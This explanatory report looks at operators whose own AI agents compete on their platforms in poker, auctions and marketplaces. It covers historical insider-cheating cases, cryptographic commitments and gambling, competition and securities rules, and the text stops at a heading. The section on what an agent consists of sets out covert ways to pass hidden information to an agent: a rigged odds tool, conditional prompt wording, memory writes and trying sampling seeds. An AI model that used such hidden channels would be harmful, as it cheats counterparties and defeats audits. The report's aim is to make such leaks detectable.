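# Proving that an AI platform's own agents cannot see other participants' hidden information

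## What is the problem with an operator that also takes part?

Many online platforms run games or markets in which each participant holds information that the rules keep from the others. A poker player has two cards that nobody else may see. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction names a price that stays secret until the deadline, and a seller may register a reserve price, the lowest it will accept. The company that runs the platform, called the operator, stores all of this information because its servers deal the cards, collect the bids and relay the offers.

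Some operators run AI agents (programs that read a situation and choose their own actions) that play, bid or trade on the operator's own platform. These are called house agents. Their opponents may be people or third-party agents, which are AI agents that act for a customer or another company. Fair play requires that a house agent receive no more information than anyone else in its position. Customers cannot check this, because all the evidence is on the operator's machines. The problem is to work out what evidence an operator could show them and how much it would prove.

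### A poker table with the house in one seat

In a six-player game of Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, the server shuffles a deck and deals each player two private cards, called hole cards. It then turns over five shared cards in three stages, with betting before the first stage and after each one. At the end, the players who have not folded compare hands. The twelve hole cards and five shared cards can decide the result. Each player sees only two of these seventeen cards at the start, while the server holds all of them and keeps a record of the hand afterwards.

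If the operator's own agent takes one seat and customers' agents take the other five, the rules allow the operator's agent to see only its own two cards, the shared cards as they appear, and the bets. But its opponents' ten hole cards are also stored on the operator's machines, perhaps in the same database. Any path that gives those cards to the operator's agent and not to its rivals is a privileged channel.

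A poker example illustrates the value of such a channel. All five shared cards have been dealt, the pot holds $100, and an opponent bets $50, so the house agent can pay $50 for a chance to win $150. If opponents bluff 30% of the time in this situation and the agent's hand beats only a bluff, calling every time earns an average of 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 50 = $10. An agent that receives the opponent's cards calls only the bluffs and earns an average of 0.3 × 150 = $45. Any single winning call could be mistaken for a correct guess that the opponent was bluffing.

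Physical casinos also seat paid players, called shills, to keep a game going. This is less worrying because the dealer deals face down and only the player holding a hand knows what it is. An online card server, however, has to store every hand to run the game.

Poker players call a house agent a house bot. The standard objection to house bots is that the house "has no way to prove" that they receive nothing sensitive from the card server, because people can very easily pass information secretly in a digital system. A broader objection is that the house cannot even prove that it does not control some of the players who appear to be customers.

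The objection is about evidence and does not accuse any particular operator of cheating. It is partly right, because the operator wrote the programs, administers the machines and keeps the logs, so any evidence it offers comes from systems it controls. But "no way" is a strong claim, and the lack of a proof does not show that one is impossible. The wider version is a separate problem, since even a perfect proof about a declared house agent would not cover an account that the operator runs under a stranger's name.

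Careful software design alone does not answer the objection. Agent Casino, a poker server for AI agents, stores each agent's hole cards in their own isolated database table, which guards against one agent's request returning another agent's cards. But the people who run the server can still change the code or read the database directly.

### The same structure in auctions and marketplaces

In a sealed-bid auction, a house agent can profit from learning a single hidden number, the best rival bid. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A house agent that values the item at $900 and cannot see the other bids might offer $800. If the server leaks that the best rival bid is $740, the house agent offers $741 and makes $159 instead of $100. If the best rival bid is $820, it offers $821 and wins an item it would have lost.

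Different auction rules change how an operator can profit from seeing bids, but they do not remove the problem. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to it does best by bidding exactly that, whatever the others do, so seeing their bids does not help it buy. Seeing the bids does help an operator that earns a commission on the sale price. If its house agent sees a top bid of $1,000, the agent can bid $999 and raise the price the winner pays to that amount.

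*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a test market in which 25 AI agents post tasks and submit sealed bids to do each other's work. Each bid contains a price and a written proposal. The agent that posted the task chooses by price, reputation and approach, while one market engine runs the rules and records the payments. An agent run by the market's operator, if it could see into such an engine, would see rivals' prices and their plans for doing the work, which may be worth more than the prices.

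Bargaining takes more messages than an auction, and an operator can read all of them if they pass through one server. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market with this design, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for restaurants and contractors. The central server has three endpoints, or addresses where agents send requests: one to register an agent, one to list the available actions, and one to carry out an action. Agents can search for businesses, send text messages, order proposals and payments, and fetch new messages.

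Every step of a deal goes through the server, from the first search to the payment. At the start, an assistant agent does not know which businesses can fill an order or at what price, and a service agent does not know a customer's budget or preferences, so they find out by asking.

A customer has reason to hide how much a purchase is worth to them. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, a fully satisfied request is worth twice the average price of its items, and the customer's gain is that value minus the price paid. A meal that averages $11 is worth $22 to the customer, so a sale at $11 leaves the customer and the restaurant with $11 each. A service agent that received the $22 figure through a privileged channel could ask $21, and a customer with no better offer would still gain $1 by accepting.

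It is not yet clear how often customers' agents will meet a platform's own agents in ordinary shopping. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that eBay's user agreement bans agents that buy on a user's behalf, while Shopify allows them if a human reviews the purchase.

### Advantages that are not at issue

A house agent can win often, and take customers' money, without seeing any hidden information, most simply by being more skilled. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) describes a group of Russian students whose program beat bots from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Alberta in computer poker contests in 2012 and 2013.

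A house agent may also have an advantage in speed, since one that runs close to the server may well answer first. Bansal and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tend to accept the first proposal that arrives, which gave a quick response 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. Some participants may also get better commercial terms. Steptoe's *Market Makers And Emerging Disclosure Risks Facing Prediction Markets* (2026) summarises lawsuits against Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The plaintiffs allege that institutional trading firms on the exchange received fee discounts, rebates and better technical access that ordinary users did not get.

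Customers may have good reason to object to all of these, but a proof that the house agent receives no hidden information would not change any of them, and an operator that offers such a proof should not claim that it does. Speed does become an information advantage in one case. An order that has reached the server but not yet appeared on other participants' screens is hidden information until it appears, so an agent that gets it early has an advantage, however brief.

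### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent built on a language model has several parts, and a secret can enter through any of them, not only through a message that reads "seat three has two kings". In *Diagon*, researchers set each agent's underlying model, its skills (packages of instructions, documents and helper scripts), its tools and its memory.

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given text. Weights usually stay fixed during play, so they cannot contain the cards in the current game, but they can contain hidden information from earlier games. If the operator trains the model on stored hands with every card face up, the weights may reflect how often a regular customer bluffs, including bluffs that nobody called.

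The prompt is the text the model reads before it acts, including standing instructions, the rules and the current state of the game. It can leak hidden information openly, or through a harmless-looking instruction to play cautiously that appears only when an opponent has a strong hand.

Tools are outside programs that the model can call, such as an odds calculator. Once all the shared cards are dealt, a player has seen seven cards, so a single opponent could hold any of 990 pairs from the remaining 45. A fair calculator returns the share of those hands that the agent beats. A rigged one looks up the opponent's actual cards and lowers the answer when the agent is behind, for example from 0.62 to 0.55. A result of 0.55 would not look suspicious in a log.

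An agent's memory is whatever it keeps from one round to the next. The agents that Liu and colleagues describe rewrite a free-text statement of their beliefs every round and also keep notes on the market. If another of the operator's programs can write to those notes, it can put a secret in them.

The sampling seed is the least obvious carrier of hidden information. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and a random-number generator usually picks among them. The seed is the generator's starting number, so the same seed with the same inputs should give the same pick. For example, a model playing poker might fold with probability 0.4 and call with probability 0.6. An operator who knows from the hidden cards that folding is right can try seeds until the pick is a fold, which takes two and a half attempts on average. The hidden information then affects the action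 through the choice of seed, even though the weights, prompt, tools and memory contain none of it and the model could have produced the fold by chance.

An operator that wants others to be able to check its house agent must first list everything the agent receives before it acts, including the seed. These are the agent's declared inputs. The operator also needs evidence linking the list to what actually ran, because the list alone is only a claim.

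### Hashes and commitments

The basic tool for committing to a claim is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, or to recover an input from its hash except by guessing inputs and testing them.

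A commitment uses a hash to fix a value now and reveal it later. Suppose that a bidder wants to lock in a bid of $740 without disclosing it. Publishing the hash of "740" would be a mistake, because a rival could hash every whole number up to 10,000 in less than a second and see which one matches. So the bidder first draws a long random string r and publishes

c = H(r, 740),

where H is the hash function. If r has 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and guessing is hopeless. After the deadline the bidder reveals r and 740, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. The bidder cannot switch to $760 at that point, because that would take a different r that gives the same c, and nobody knows how to find one. Poker needs the same precaution: two hole cards allow only 1,326 combinations, so a bare hash of them would hide nothing.

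An operator can commit in this way to a set of weights, a prompt or a sampling seed. Publishing a commitment to the seed before the deal prevents the operator from trying seeds until one produces a fold, as long as it cannot also choose the shuffle to suit the seed.

A commitment cannot restrict who reads the value. PokerRoom AI's *AI vs AI Poker Platform*, the home page of a small poker site for bots only, advertises a cryptographic seed for the shuffle of every hand, which lets users verify the deal after the game. Such a check can give good evidence that nobody rearranged the deck during the hand. But the site also seats about 400 of its own bots beside its customers' bots, and the check would pass even if every one of them had seen the deck.

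### Why operators run house agents, and why customers want proof

Many operators have a practical reason to take part in their own games, though staying out would be the simplest way to avoid the problem. People who log on to a poker site and find empty tables leave, as Bloomberg's account explains, and some poker clubs invited in "liquidity bots" to keep games running. Customers who bring bots also need opponents, and PokerRoom AI promises that its house bots fill the tables "so your bot never waits". The makers of the Russian bot later set up a company, Deeplay, to sell bots to poker sites. An operator that buys its house agent from an outside firm can vouch for what it sends to the agent, but may know little about what is inside.

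Exchanges face a similar problem to the empty table. Trading firms hesitate to commit money to a new market until it has volume, and volume does not come until somebody offers prices. *CFTC Rule Proposal* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes this argument from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts in the United States. The CFTC thinks a trading firm with the same owner as the exchange may supply the first prices when independent firms will not. In July 2026 it knew of about eight such firms, and said they were most common in prediction markets, which list many small, short-lived contracts.

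Since 2021, an affiliate of Kalshi has traded on Kalshi's own exchange. In its *Notice of Affiliate Entity Member* (2021), Kalshi told members that the affiliate, Kalshi Trading, was a profit-making business meant to support liquidity and that it often accounted for a substantial part of quotations and volume. Two of Kalshi Trading's directors also sat on the exchange's board. Kalshi promised "strict informational barriers" between the two companies, but the notice gave members no way to check them. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, was recruiting an internal trading team that could trade against Polymarket's customers, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Builds In-House Trading Team as It Re-Enters the US* (2025). Customers have the same reason to worry about what information an affiliate receives whether people or AI agents place its orders.

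That worry applies even if the operator is honest. When a house agent wins, the money comes from a customer, and the operator has a stake in the result. The operator usually polices the platform too. O'Boyle quotes the CFTC's point that an exchange which investigates its own affiliate is investigating a source of its own revenue. Mondaq's *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny*, a legal analysis of the same proposal, lists the misuse of non-public information among the CFTC's concerns and adds a less obvious one, that the mere appearance of a conflict can undermine confidence even where the exchange treats everyone alike. Because this can happen to an honest operator too, it has to be able to show that it is honest.

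Customers have also learned to doubt audits, the usual substitute for proof. One member of the public told the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, that outside firms had regularly audited UltimateBet, a poker site where insiders could see every player's hole cards.

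## What has happened when operators could see hidden information?

A program on UltimateBet's servers read players' cards for more than two years. If outside firms did audit the site regularly, they missed it. Its sister site, Absolute Poker, had a similar scandal a few months earlier. Stock-trading platforms have also had cases, in which the operator's own trader had the advantage.

### Absolute Poker

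In August 2007 a newcomer called Greycat began winning large sums at Absolute Poker, a site run from Costa Rica. Todd Witteles, a professional player, thought Greycat was a bad player on a lucky run and lost $15,000. He told reporters that the cheating might have gone unnoticed if Greycat had not mocked him in the chat box. His account appears in *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (HeraldNet, 2008), which carries an investigation by The Washington Post and 60 Minutes.

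On 12 September an account called Potripper won a tournament on the site and collected $428,520. It played its last 20 hands against Marco Johnson and won them all. In one hand Johnson bet all his chips on a bluff, and Potripper called with ten high, a hand that beats almost nothing except a bluff. Johnson asked the site for a record of the hands. According to Card Player's *Possible Absolute Poker Security Breach Investigated*, he received a spreadsheet of 65,536 lines containing far more than he had requested.

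Unlike an ordinary hand record, this file included the hole cards that other players never showed, along with the email addresses, IP addresses and account numbers of some players and observers. Nat Arem, a former auditor, wrote a program to decode it. He and a few other players, including the lawyer Serge Ravitch, then compared Potripper's bets with its opponents' cards. Hand after hand, Potripper had lost as little as possible when it was behind and won as much as possible when it was ahead. The file also showed that an observer, account number 363, arrived at Potripper's table after the second hand and apparently never left. The account was probably one of the first on the site, because its number was so low.

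The company at first told players that it had no superuser account, meaning one that can see everybody's cards, and its internal investigation concluded that it was "impossible for any person, device, program, script or other means" to see them. Then the site's regulator, a gaming commission in the Mohawk territory of Kahnawake near Montreal, hired an outside auditor. Two days after the commission announced this, the company admitted an internal breach.

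The commission ruled in January 2008. Card Player's *Absolute Poker Fined $500,000 for Security Breach* reported that a flaw in the way the site recorded hands had let an insider see every card during a hand. The insider passed the information on, and seven usernames profited from it over six weeks. The account used to see the cards may therefore not have been the one used to bet, and a complete log of what the server sent to Potripper might have contained nothing improper.

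Absolute Poker refunded $1.6 million to the players who had lost money. The commission found no evidence that the company itself had gained, and much of the company's $500,000 fine was for deleting logs and not reporting the breach within 24 hours. HeraldNet also reported that the company had secretly agreed not to name or sue the cheat, a consultant with managerial duties, in return for a full explanation of his method.

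### UltimateBet

A day after that ruling, managers at UltimateBet received complaints about an account called NioNio. The two sites had shared an owner since 2006. David Paredes, who worked at a hedge fund, had lost $70,000 to NioNio the previous July but became suspicious only after comparing notes with another player who had lost to the account. They analysed their records and found that NioNio had won $300,000 in one short stretch while hardly ever losing. Another player calculated that such a run was about as likely as winning the Powerball jackpot three days in a row. The group then found seven more suspicious accounts, which had won $1.5 million between them.

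At UltimateBet, somebody had built the channel on purpose. In its final decision, which Gaming Intelligence summarised, the commission found that illicit software had been on the site's servers since before November 2005 without management's knowledge. A cheat logged in through the normal poker program with an account called AuditMonster2, which opened the hidden software and displayed the hole cards. The cheats then bet from other accounts. The commission counted 23 of these, which had used 117 usernames because the cheats kept changing them.

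The Kahnawake Gaming Commission (2008) named Russell Hamilton, a former world poker champion who had been part of UltimateBet's affiliate programme, as the main person responsible and main beneficiary. His lawyer denied it. UltimateBet's new owner refunded $22.05 million and paid a $1.5 million fine plus the cost of the investigation. According to Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*, the commission also gave law enforcement the names of 31 other people and let the site keep its licence.

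The estimated start of the cheating at UltimateBet moved back by almost three years during the inquiry. The company first dated it to March 2006 and later to January 2005. The commission put it at May 2004 in its first findings and at June 2003 in its last. Players who lost money in 2003 had no way to know that those games were part of the scandal until the final report, about six years later.

The site's officials also conceded that the cheats' win rates should have triggered an investigation. They said the previous owners had classed these accounts as VIPs, which exempted them from the usual scrutiny. The new owner said it had examined the company's finances and operations before buying it but had not found the software. Frank Catania, a former New Jersey gambling regulator whom the commission hired to investigate, told reporters that the new owner had made no technical checks.

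### Pipeline

In both poker cases, insiders cheated customers and, as far as the regulator could tell, the company did not profit. The trading cases are closer to the problem of the house agent because the operator, or a company it owned, was trading.

A dark pool is a private share-trading platform that shows its customers little about each other's orders. Pension funds and other large investors use dark pools because a visible order for half a million shares attracts traders who buy first and sell to the investor at a higher price. Pipeline opened a dark pool in 2004 and advertised it as "predator-proof". When a customer placed a large order, the stock's symbol turned orange on every other customer's screen. The screens did not show the order's price, its size, or whether the customer was buying or selling.

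The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, found that most customers were trading with Pipeline itself. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), a wholly owned affiliate took part in 97.5% of the shares traded in the first four months, and in about 80% of the volume up to the end of 2009. The affiliate gave early customers somebody to trade with, as house bots do on a poker site. Pipeline told most customers only that unspecified affiliates might be trading, and it changed the affiliate's name to hide the connection.

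The affiliate made money by guessing whether the hidden order behind an orange light was to buy or to sell. Suppose a customer places a hidden order to buy 50,000 shares at $50.00. If the affiliate guesses that the customer is a buyer, it can buy 50,000 shares on the public exchanges at an average of $50.05, pushing the price up to $50.10, and then sell them to the customer at that price. The affiliate makes $2,500, and the customer pays $5,000 more than it would have at $50.00. But if the customer is actually selling, the affiliate is left with 50,000 shares that it must sell, probably at a loss. Anything that improved the affiliate's guesses could therefore increase its profits.

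Pipeline gave its affiliate a data feed of the orange lights that signalled orders, together with the range of prices that Pipeline considered reasonable for each stock. Most customers had to watch the lights on a screen, and Pipeline refused the feed to at least one of them for fear that the customer would use it to exploit others. The affiliate used the feed to build a database of when each light went on and off. Pipeline kept a light on for a random interval after an order had gone, to hide exactly when that happened, but told the affiliate the exact limits of the interval. It also let the affiliate influence the minimum order sizes that were meant to keep out predatory traders.

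Confidential data leaked too, although less often. Until the spring of 2006, the research director who managed the affiliate could also see customers' identities and the side, size and price of their orders. For most of that time he traded for the affiliate as well. The SEC found that he generally received this information after the trades were complete and was not trying to take advantage of anyone. But the head of the help desk once telephoned the affiliate's head trader with the direction and exact size of a customer's interest in a stock.

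In June 2009 Pipeline assured its customers that affiliates "have no access to order or trade data of other subscribers" and that they received the same information about the lights as everybody else. The second claim was nearly true. Other customers could see the lights but, unlike the affiliates, could not easily turn them into a computer-searchable record. An operator that declares what its house agent receives would therefore have to state the form and timing of each input as well as its content.

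The gain is hard to measure. The affiliate lost about $19.7 million on its trades from 2004 to 2006, roughly broke even in 2007, and made $32.2 million over the next three years. Over its whole life, its running costs exceeded its trading gains. But its trades also earned Pipeline commissions and made the market look busy, and Pipeline's press releases presented that activity as growing customer demand.

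Pipeline's preferred measure would have reassured customers who tried to check their prices. It compared each trade with the average market price from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after it. In the example above, if the affiliate bought half an hour before it sold to the customer, the average would already be about $50.10 and the customer's price would look fair. Pipeline also used this measure to decide which customers to discipline, and it never disciplined the affiliate.

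Pipeline settled without admitting or denying the findings. The company paid $1 million and its two top executives paid $100,000 each, according to the SEC's *Alternative Trading System Agrees to Settle Charges* (2011). A whistleblower contributed to the investigation. Compliance Week identified him as a former trader at the affiliate who had filled a notebook with notes about trades, calls and meetings.

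### ITG

ITG, an American broker, ran a dark pool called POSIT and told the public that it traded only on behalf of customers. In 2010 it set up its own trading desk, Project Omega, without telling customers. The desk got a live view of customers' orders by connecting to a software tool that ITG's sales and support staff used. The SEC (2015) found that Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, 262 million of them with customers in POSIT.

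Omega's main strategy required very little guessing. Suppose that buyers on the public exchanges are offering $20.00 for a share and sellers are asking $20.02. Omega sees that a customer, another brokerage firm, has an open order to buy. It buys shares at $20.00 and sells them to the customer in POSIT at $20.02, earning two cents a share. This works only if the customer's order is set to pay the seller's price, so Omega took steps to make sure that the orders it traded against were set that way.

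The whole project earned $2,081,034, an average of less than a fifth of a cent per share. A customer looking at a single trade would have seen an ordinary price within the market's quotes. This case is the closest here to a house agent with a privileged channel because a program, though a conventional trading algorithm, received the hidden orders and acted on them automatically.

Mondaq's *SEC Sanctions Dark Pool Operator and Affiliated High Frequency Trader* notes that ITG's compliance department had issued several memoranda barring the desk from information about customers' orders. The memoranda did not stop the software tool from accepting the connection.

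ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid $20.3 million, including an $18 million penalty that was more than eight times what Omega had earned. The SEC did not say in its announcement what prompted the investigation. In 2018, ITG paid another $12 million to settle separate SEC charges about its dark pool, without admitting or denying the findings.

### Virtu

Virtu, a large trading firm that later acquired ITG, traded with its own money and carried out orders for institutional investors. It told those investors that "information barriers" kept their data from its own traders, a promise much like the one Kalshi gave its members about its affiliate. The SEC sued Virtu in September 2023 and alleged that the barrier had not worked between January 2018 and April 2019. Stempel reported for Reuters that almost any employee of the brokerage could allegedly look up customers' names and trades during that time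 with a "widely known and frequently shared generic user name and password".

Virtu disputed the importance of this. It said it had voluntarily told the SEC about the problem in 2019, and that the problem arose when it moved a newly acquired business into a back-office database. Its parent company, Virtu Financial, described the lawsuit as being about "hypothetical internal access to data".

A judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, according to National Law Review, but it never reached trial. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) summarises the final judgment of December 2025. The brokerage paid $2.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the court barred it from future violations of the rule on protecting such information. The SEC dropped every other claim, including all those against the parent company. The remaining claim concerned inadequate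 policies, so the SEC did not have to show that any trader had used the data.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | Period | Money involved | What exposed it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Poker | six weeks in 2007 | $1.6 million refunded | players, using hand records | $500,000 |
| UltimateBet | June 2003 to December 2007 | $22.05 million refunded | players, using hand records | $1.5 million plus costs |
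| Pipeline | 2004 to 2010 | $32.2 million in trading profits, 2008 to 2010, after earlier losses | SEC investigation, with a whistleblower's help | $1.2 million |
| ITG | eight months in 2010 | $2.1 million in revenue | SEC investigation, trigger not announced | $20.3 million |
| Virtu | January 2018 to April 2019 | no gain shown | the company's own report, by its account | $2.5 million |

Players exposed the two poker cases because the cheats were greedy and because anyone who knows the hole cards can compare them with the bets. Ravitch said that nobody would have suspected Potripper if it had deliberately lost a few hands. The players were also lucky, because Absolute Poker should never have sent the most useful file. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how common such cheating is, since a more patient cheat could well have stayed hidden.

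Misuse of hidden information is harder for dark pool customers to detect than for poker players, because no showdown reveals what the other side knew and a share price can move against a buyer for many reasons. Even with Pipeline's internal records, the SEC would not attribute all of the customers' worse prices to the affiliate, and noted that other factors might have caused much of the difference. A customer with only its own trades could not have determined how much the affiliate was responsible.

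Whistleblowers can supply information that customers lack, but they risk being identified. During the Pipeline investigation, an SEC lawyer showed the trader's notebook to an executive, who recognised the handwriting and told colleagues who the whistleblower was. After the press called this a blunder, the head of the SEC's New York office replied in a letter that the lawyers had shown the notebook deliberately and had not exposed the whistleblower. The Race to the Bottom's *The SEC and Whitleblowers* reproduces the letter. Platforms that replace traders with AI agents may also have fewer potential whistleblowers, because perhaps only a handful of engineers would know what goes into an agent's prompt, whereas Pipeline's affiliate employed people who took telephone calls and wrote things down.

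The regulators' record is mixed. In the poker cases, the commission acted only after players had published their findings. HeraldNet reported that the commission collected fees from the 450 sites it licensed and would not disclose how many staff it had. But players could only show that somebody was seeing their cards. Finding the hidden software and the account that opened it required an investigation with access to UltimateBet's systems. Lawsuits uncovered none of the five cases, and all the SEC cases ended in settlements, so no trial tested the evidence.

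Operators' own checks gave the most uneven results. Absolute Poker investigated itself and wrongly reported that nobody could see players' hidden cards, and UltimateBet's new owner bought the site without noticing the software that exposed them. Virtu apparently did find and report its problem, but its report covered who had been able to look at the data, and the settlement did not resolve whether any trader had used it.

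## What do existing rules require of an operator that competes on its own platform?

Few existing rules mention AI agents that an operator runs on its own platform, but regulators have dealt with older forms of the same conflict of interest. Gambling regulators have rules on poker bots, competition authorities have rules on marketplaces that also sell goods, and securities law covers brokers that also trade for themselves. Some of these rules require disclosure, so the operator must tell customers that it is taking part. Others require information barriers, which let the operator take part but keep customers' hidden information away from the people or programs that act for it. Others ban the operator from taking part.

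### Rules that require disclosure

Britain's rule on house bots requires only disclosure. It applies to peer-to-peer gambling, in which customers bet against each other and the site usually takes a fee. Under requirement 16C of the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*, an operator that uses programs to gamble on its own behalf in such games must clearly tell customers that it does so, in a place that is easy to find. The guidance gives poker robots as its example and recommends notices on the home page and in the help pages.

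A customer who reads such a notice knows that the site runs bots, but not which opponents are bots or what the bots can see. Under Requirement 16A, the site must also warn customers that they may face programs run by other customers. A British player may therefore know that any opponent could be a program, but not whether the site or another customer runs it.

*GLI-19* (2020), a technical standard for online gambling systems, is more specific. Its publisher, Gaming Laboratories International, is an American company that tests gambling equipment. The standard has no legal force of its own, but any regulator can adopt all or part of it. It requires the platform to disclose clearly when a "virtual opponent" is participating. In peer-to-peer games, the platform must also tell everyone else in the session who is playing with house money.

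The draft of the next version, Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-19* (2026), came out in July 2026. It defines a virtual opponent as a computer-based player that "effectively mimics the actions of a live player", which fits a house agent in a poker game well. The operator would have to tell customers before they bet how it may use virtual opponents, and show on screen when they are facing one.

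Labelling each house agent at the table helps customers more than a general notice, because they can start collecting that agent's hands at once. The players who exposed UltimateBet first had to work out which accounts to suspect. But a label does not limit what information the agent receives, and customers still have to trust the operator to label every account it runs.

### Rules that restrict what the operator's side may know

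GLI-19 version 3.0 also requires the platform to prevent a virtual opponent from basing a decision on "privileged information of the live player", unless the platform has told the player otherwise. This is close to the promise customers want from a house agent, but it has two weaknesses.

The phrase "of the live player" in version 3.0 clearly covers a customer's hole cards. But a literal reading might allow the server to leak the next shared card to the house agent, because that card does not belong to any player. The 2026 draft adds "non-public information" to the list, which should cover undealt cards, although its glossary defines neither that term nor "privileged information".

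The draft's other weakness is that it keeps the exception for disclosure. An operator could let its agent read customers' cards and still satisfy the barrier requirement, as long as it told them. That makes some sense when one program runs both the game and the computer opponent, and players accept that the opponent knows everything. Few people would knowingly play poker for money on those terms, so the more realistic danger is that customers might accept a vaguely worded notice without understanding what it permits.

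The draft may encourage vague notices. It bars a virtual opponent from using "player behavior" to make decisions unless the operator discloses this. Read literally, the rule would require disclosure before a house agent could consider that its opponent had folded the last five hands, which any human player would notice. Operators whose agents play normal poker would therefore have to give some notice, and they have little reason to word it narrowly. The draft also bars virtual opponents from adapting to a particular customer in ways that disadvantage that customer, unless the regulator approves. A separate paragraph prohibits unfair advantages obtained through cheats or undisclosed functions, and a regulator might use it against a misleading notice.

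Other parts of GLI-19 are much stricter about secrets. Some slot machines pay a jackpot when it reaches a hidden amount. Version 3.0 requires that amount to "remain unknown at all times" and that nobody be able to access it. Telling customers about a leak would not excuse it. For games played both in a casino and online, the standard also requires that online players get the same information as players in the room. A similar rule for house agents would require the operator to give its agent exactly the information a customer in the same seat would get.

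Ontario's rule is stricter than GLI-19's on virtual opponents. Standard 4.23 of AGCO, the province's gambling regulator, prohibits access during a game to information such as a player's hand in a way that gives an advantage to any player other than its owner. The rule has no exception for access that the operator discloses. It is less clear whether "any player" includes a program that the operator runs. The words "during games" also leave room for an operator to train its agent on stored hands after play ends.

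### Marketplaces and brokers

Article 6(2) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts "gatekeepers", the large platforms designated by the European Commission, when they compete with businesses that sell on their platforms. According to the text in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, a gatekeeper may not use non-public data from its business users to compete with them. The ban also covers data that those businesses' customers generate or provide.

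This rule covers only some house agents. Suppose a gatekeeper's marketplace also sells kitchen equipment through its own sales agent. If the agent reads a rival shop's unpublished discounts and undercuts them, the operator breaks the rule. If the agent reads a shopper's private budget and raises its price, the case is less clear, because the shopper is not a business user and the operator is using the data to bargain with the shopper. The rule does not protect poker players, and a new marketplace for AI agents would probably be too small to count as a gatekeeper.

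The Digital Markets Act requires more evidence from operators than the gambling rules do. Under Article 8, a gatekeeper must "ensure and demonstrate" compliance. It must send the Commission a detailed report on its measures within six months of designation, publish a summary, and update both at least once a year. It can ask the Commission whether a planned measure would be effective, though the Commission may decline to answer. Article 13 also prohibits technical or contractual workarounds, so passing the data to an affiliate should not exempt an operator.

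Customers still see only the summary. A shop that suspects a gatekeeper's sales agent of reading its discounts would learn from it what measures the gatekeeper says it has taken, but would have to rely on the Commission to find out whether they work.

Amazon, which runs a marketplace and competes with independent sellers on it, accepted a similar restriction before the Digital Markets Act applied to it. The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data* (2022) records that the Commission opened a formal investigation into Amazon's use of those sellers' non-public data in July 2019. Three and a half years later, the Commission made a set of promises by Amazon legally binding. Cuatrecasas' *The European Commission accepts Amazon’s commitments and closes its investigation*, a law firm's summary, notes that the case ended without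 a sanction.

According to Cuatrecasas, Amazon agreed not to use data "relating to, or derived from" independent sellers' activities for its retail business. The word "derived" ought to cover a sales forecast built from those sellers' records, and perhaps a model trained on them. RTTNews' *EC Accepts Amazon's Commitments On E-Commerce Marketplace* (2022) reported that the promise covers Amazon's algorithmic tools as well as its employees. An operator bound by similar wording could not defend its AI agents' use of such data by arguing that no person had seen it.

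Amazon improved its promises to the EU after sellers, consumer groups and academics commented on an earlier version, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the decision to make binding commitments*. An independent trustee monitors compliance, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Amazon’s EU pledges to be legally binding*. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Amazon could "no longer abuse its dual role". Amazon still both runs the marketplace and sells on it.

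American securities law requires a similar barrier inside brokerage firms. A broker must establish, maintain and enforce written policies that are reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of important non-public information. A firm can therefore break the rule even if no trader used the data, which is why the SEC could settle with Virtu. But written policies protect information only if the firm enforces them, as the memoranda at ITG showed.

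### Access, use and precautions

These barriers differ in what a regulator has to show to prove a breach. For example, a poker site's server might send a complete record of the table to the machine that runs the house agent. A script then deletes the opponents' cards, and the language model receives the rest. If the script fails for an hour, the opponents' cards end up in the prompt.

Ontario's rule concerns access, so if a house agent counts as a player, the regulator would mainly have to show that having access to the cards for that hour gave the agent an advantage. Version 3.0 of GLI-19 concerns use, so the operator could argue that the agent ignored the cards and would have made the same bets anyway. Under a rule like the one for American brokers, compliance would depend on the operator's precautions. Sending all the cards to the agent's machine and relying on one script to remove them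 might be a breach even if the script had never failed.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, RTS 16C | sites with peer-to-peer gambling | running house bots without a clear notice |
| GLI-19, version 3.0 | operators whose regulator has adopted it | an undisclosed virtual opponent, or one that uses a player's privileged information without disclosure |
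| Ontario, standard 4.23 | operators of online games in Ontario | making a player's cards accessible to another player's advantage during a game |
| New Jersey, 13:69O-1.5(p) | sites with peer-to-peer table games | running automated players without authorisation |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(2) | designated gatekeepers | using business users' non-public data to compete with them |
| US brokers' duty | brokerage firms | inadequate policies against misuse |

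A rule that bars access to hidden information suits house agents best, because it is easier to show what reached an agent than what influenced it. An operator that keeps other players' cards off the agent's machine also has a simpler claim to defend than one that admits the cards were there but denies using them. However, access rules also penalize harmless mistakes, and operators can reasonably object to a large fine for a leak that changed no bets.

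### A bill on equal access

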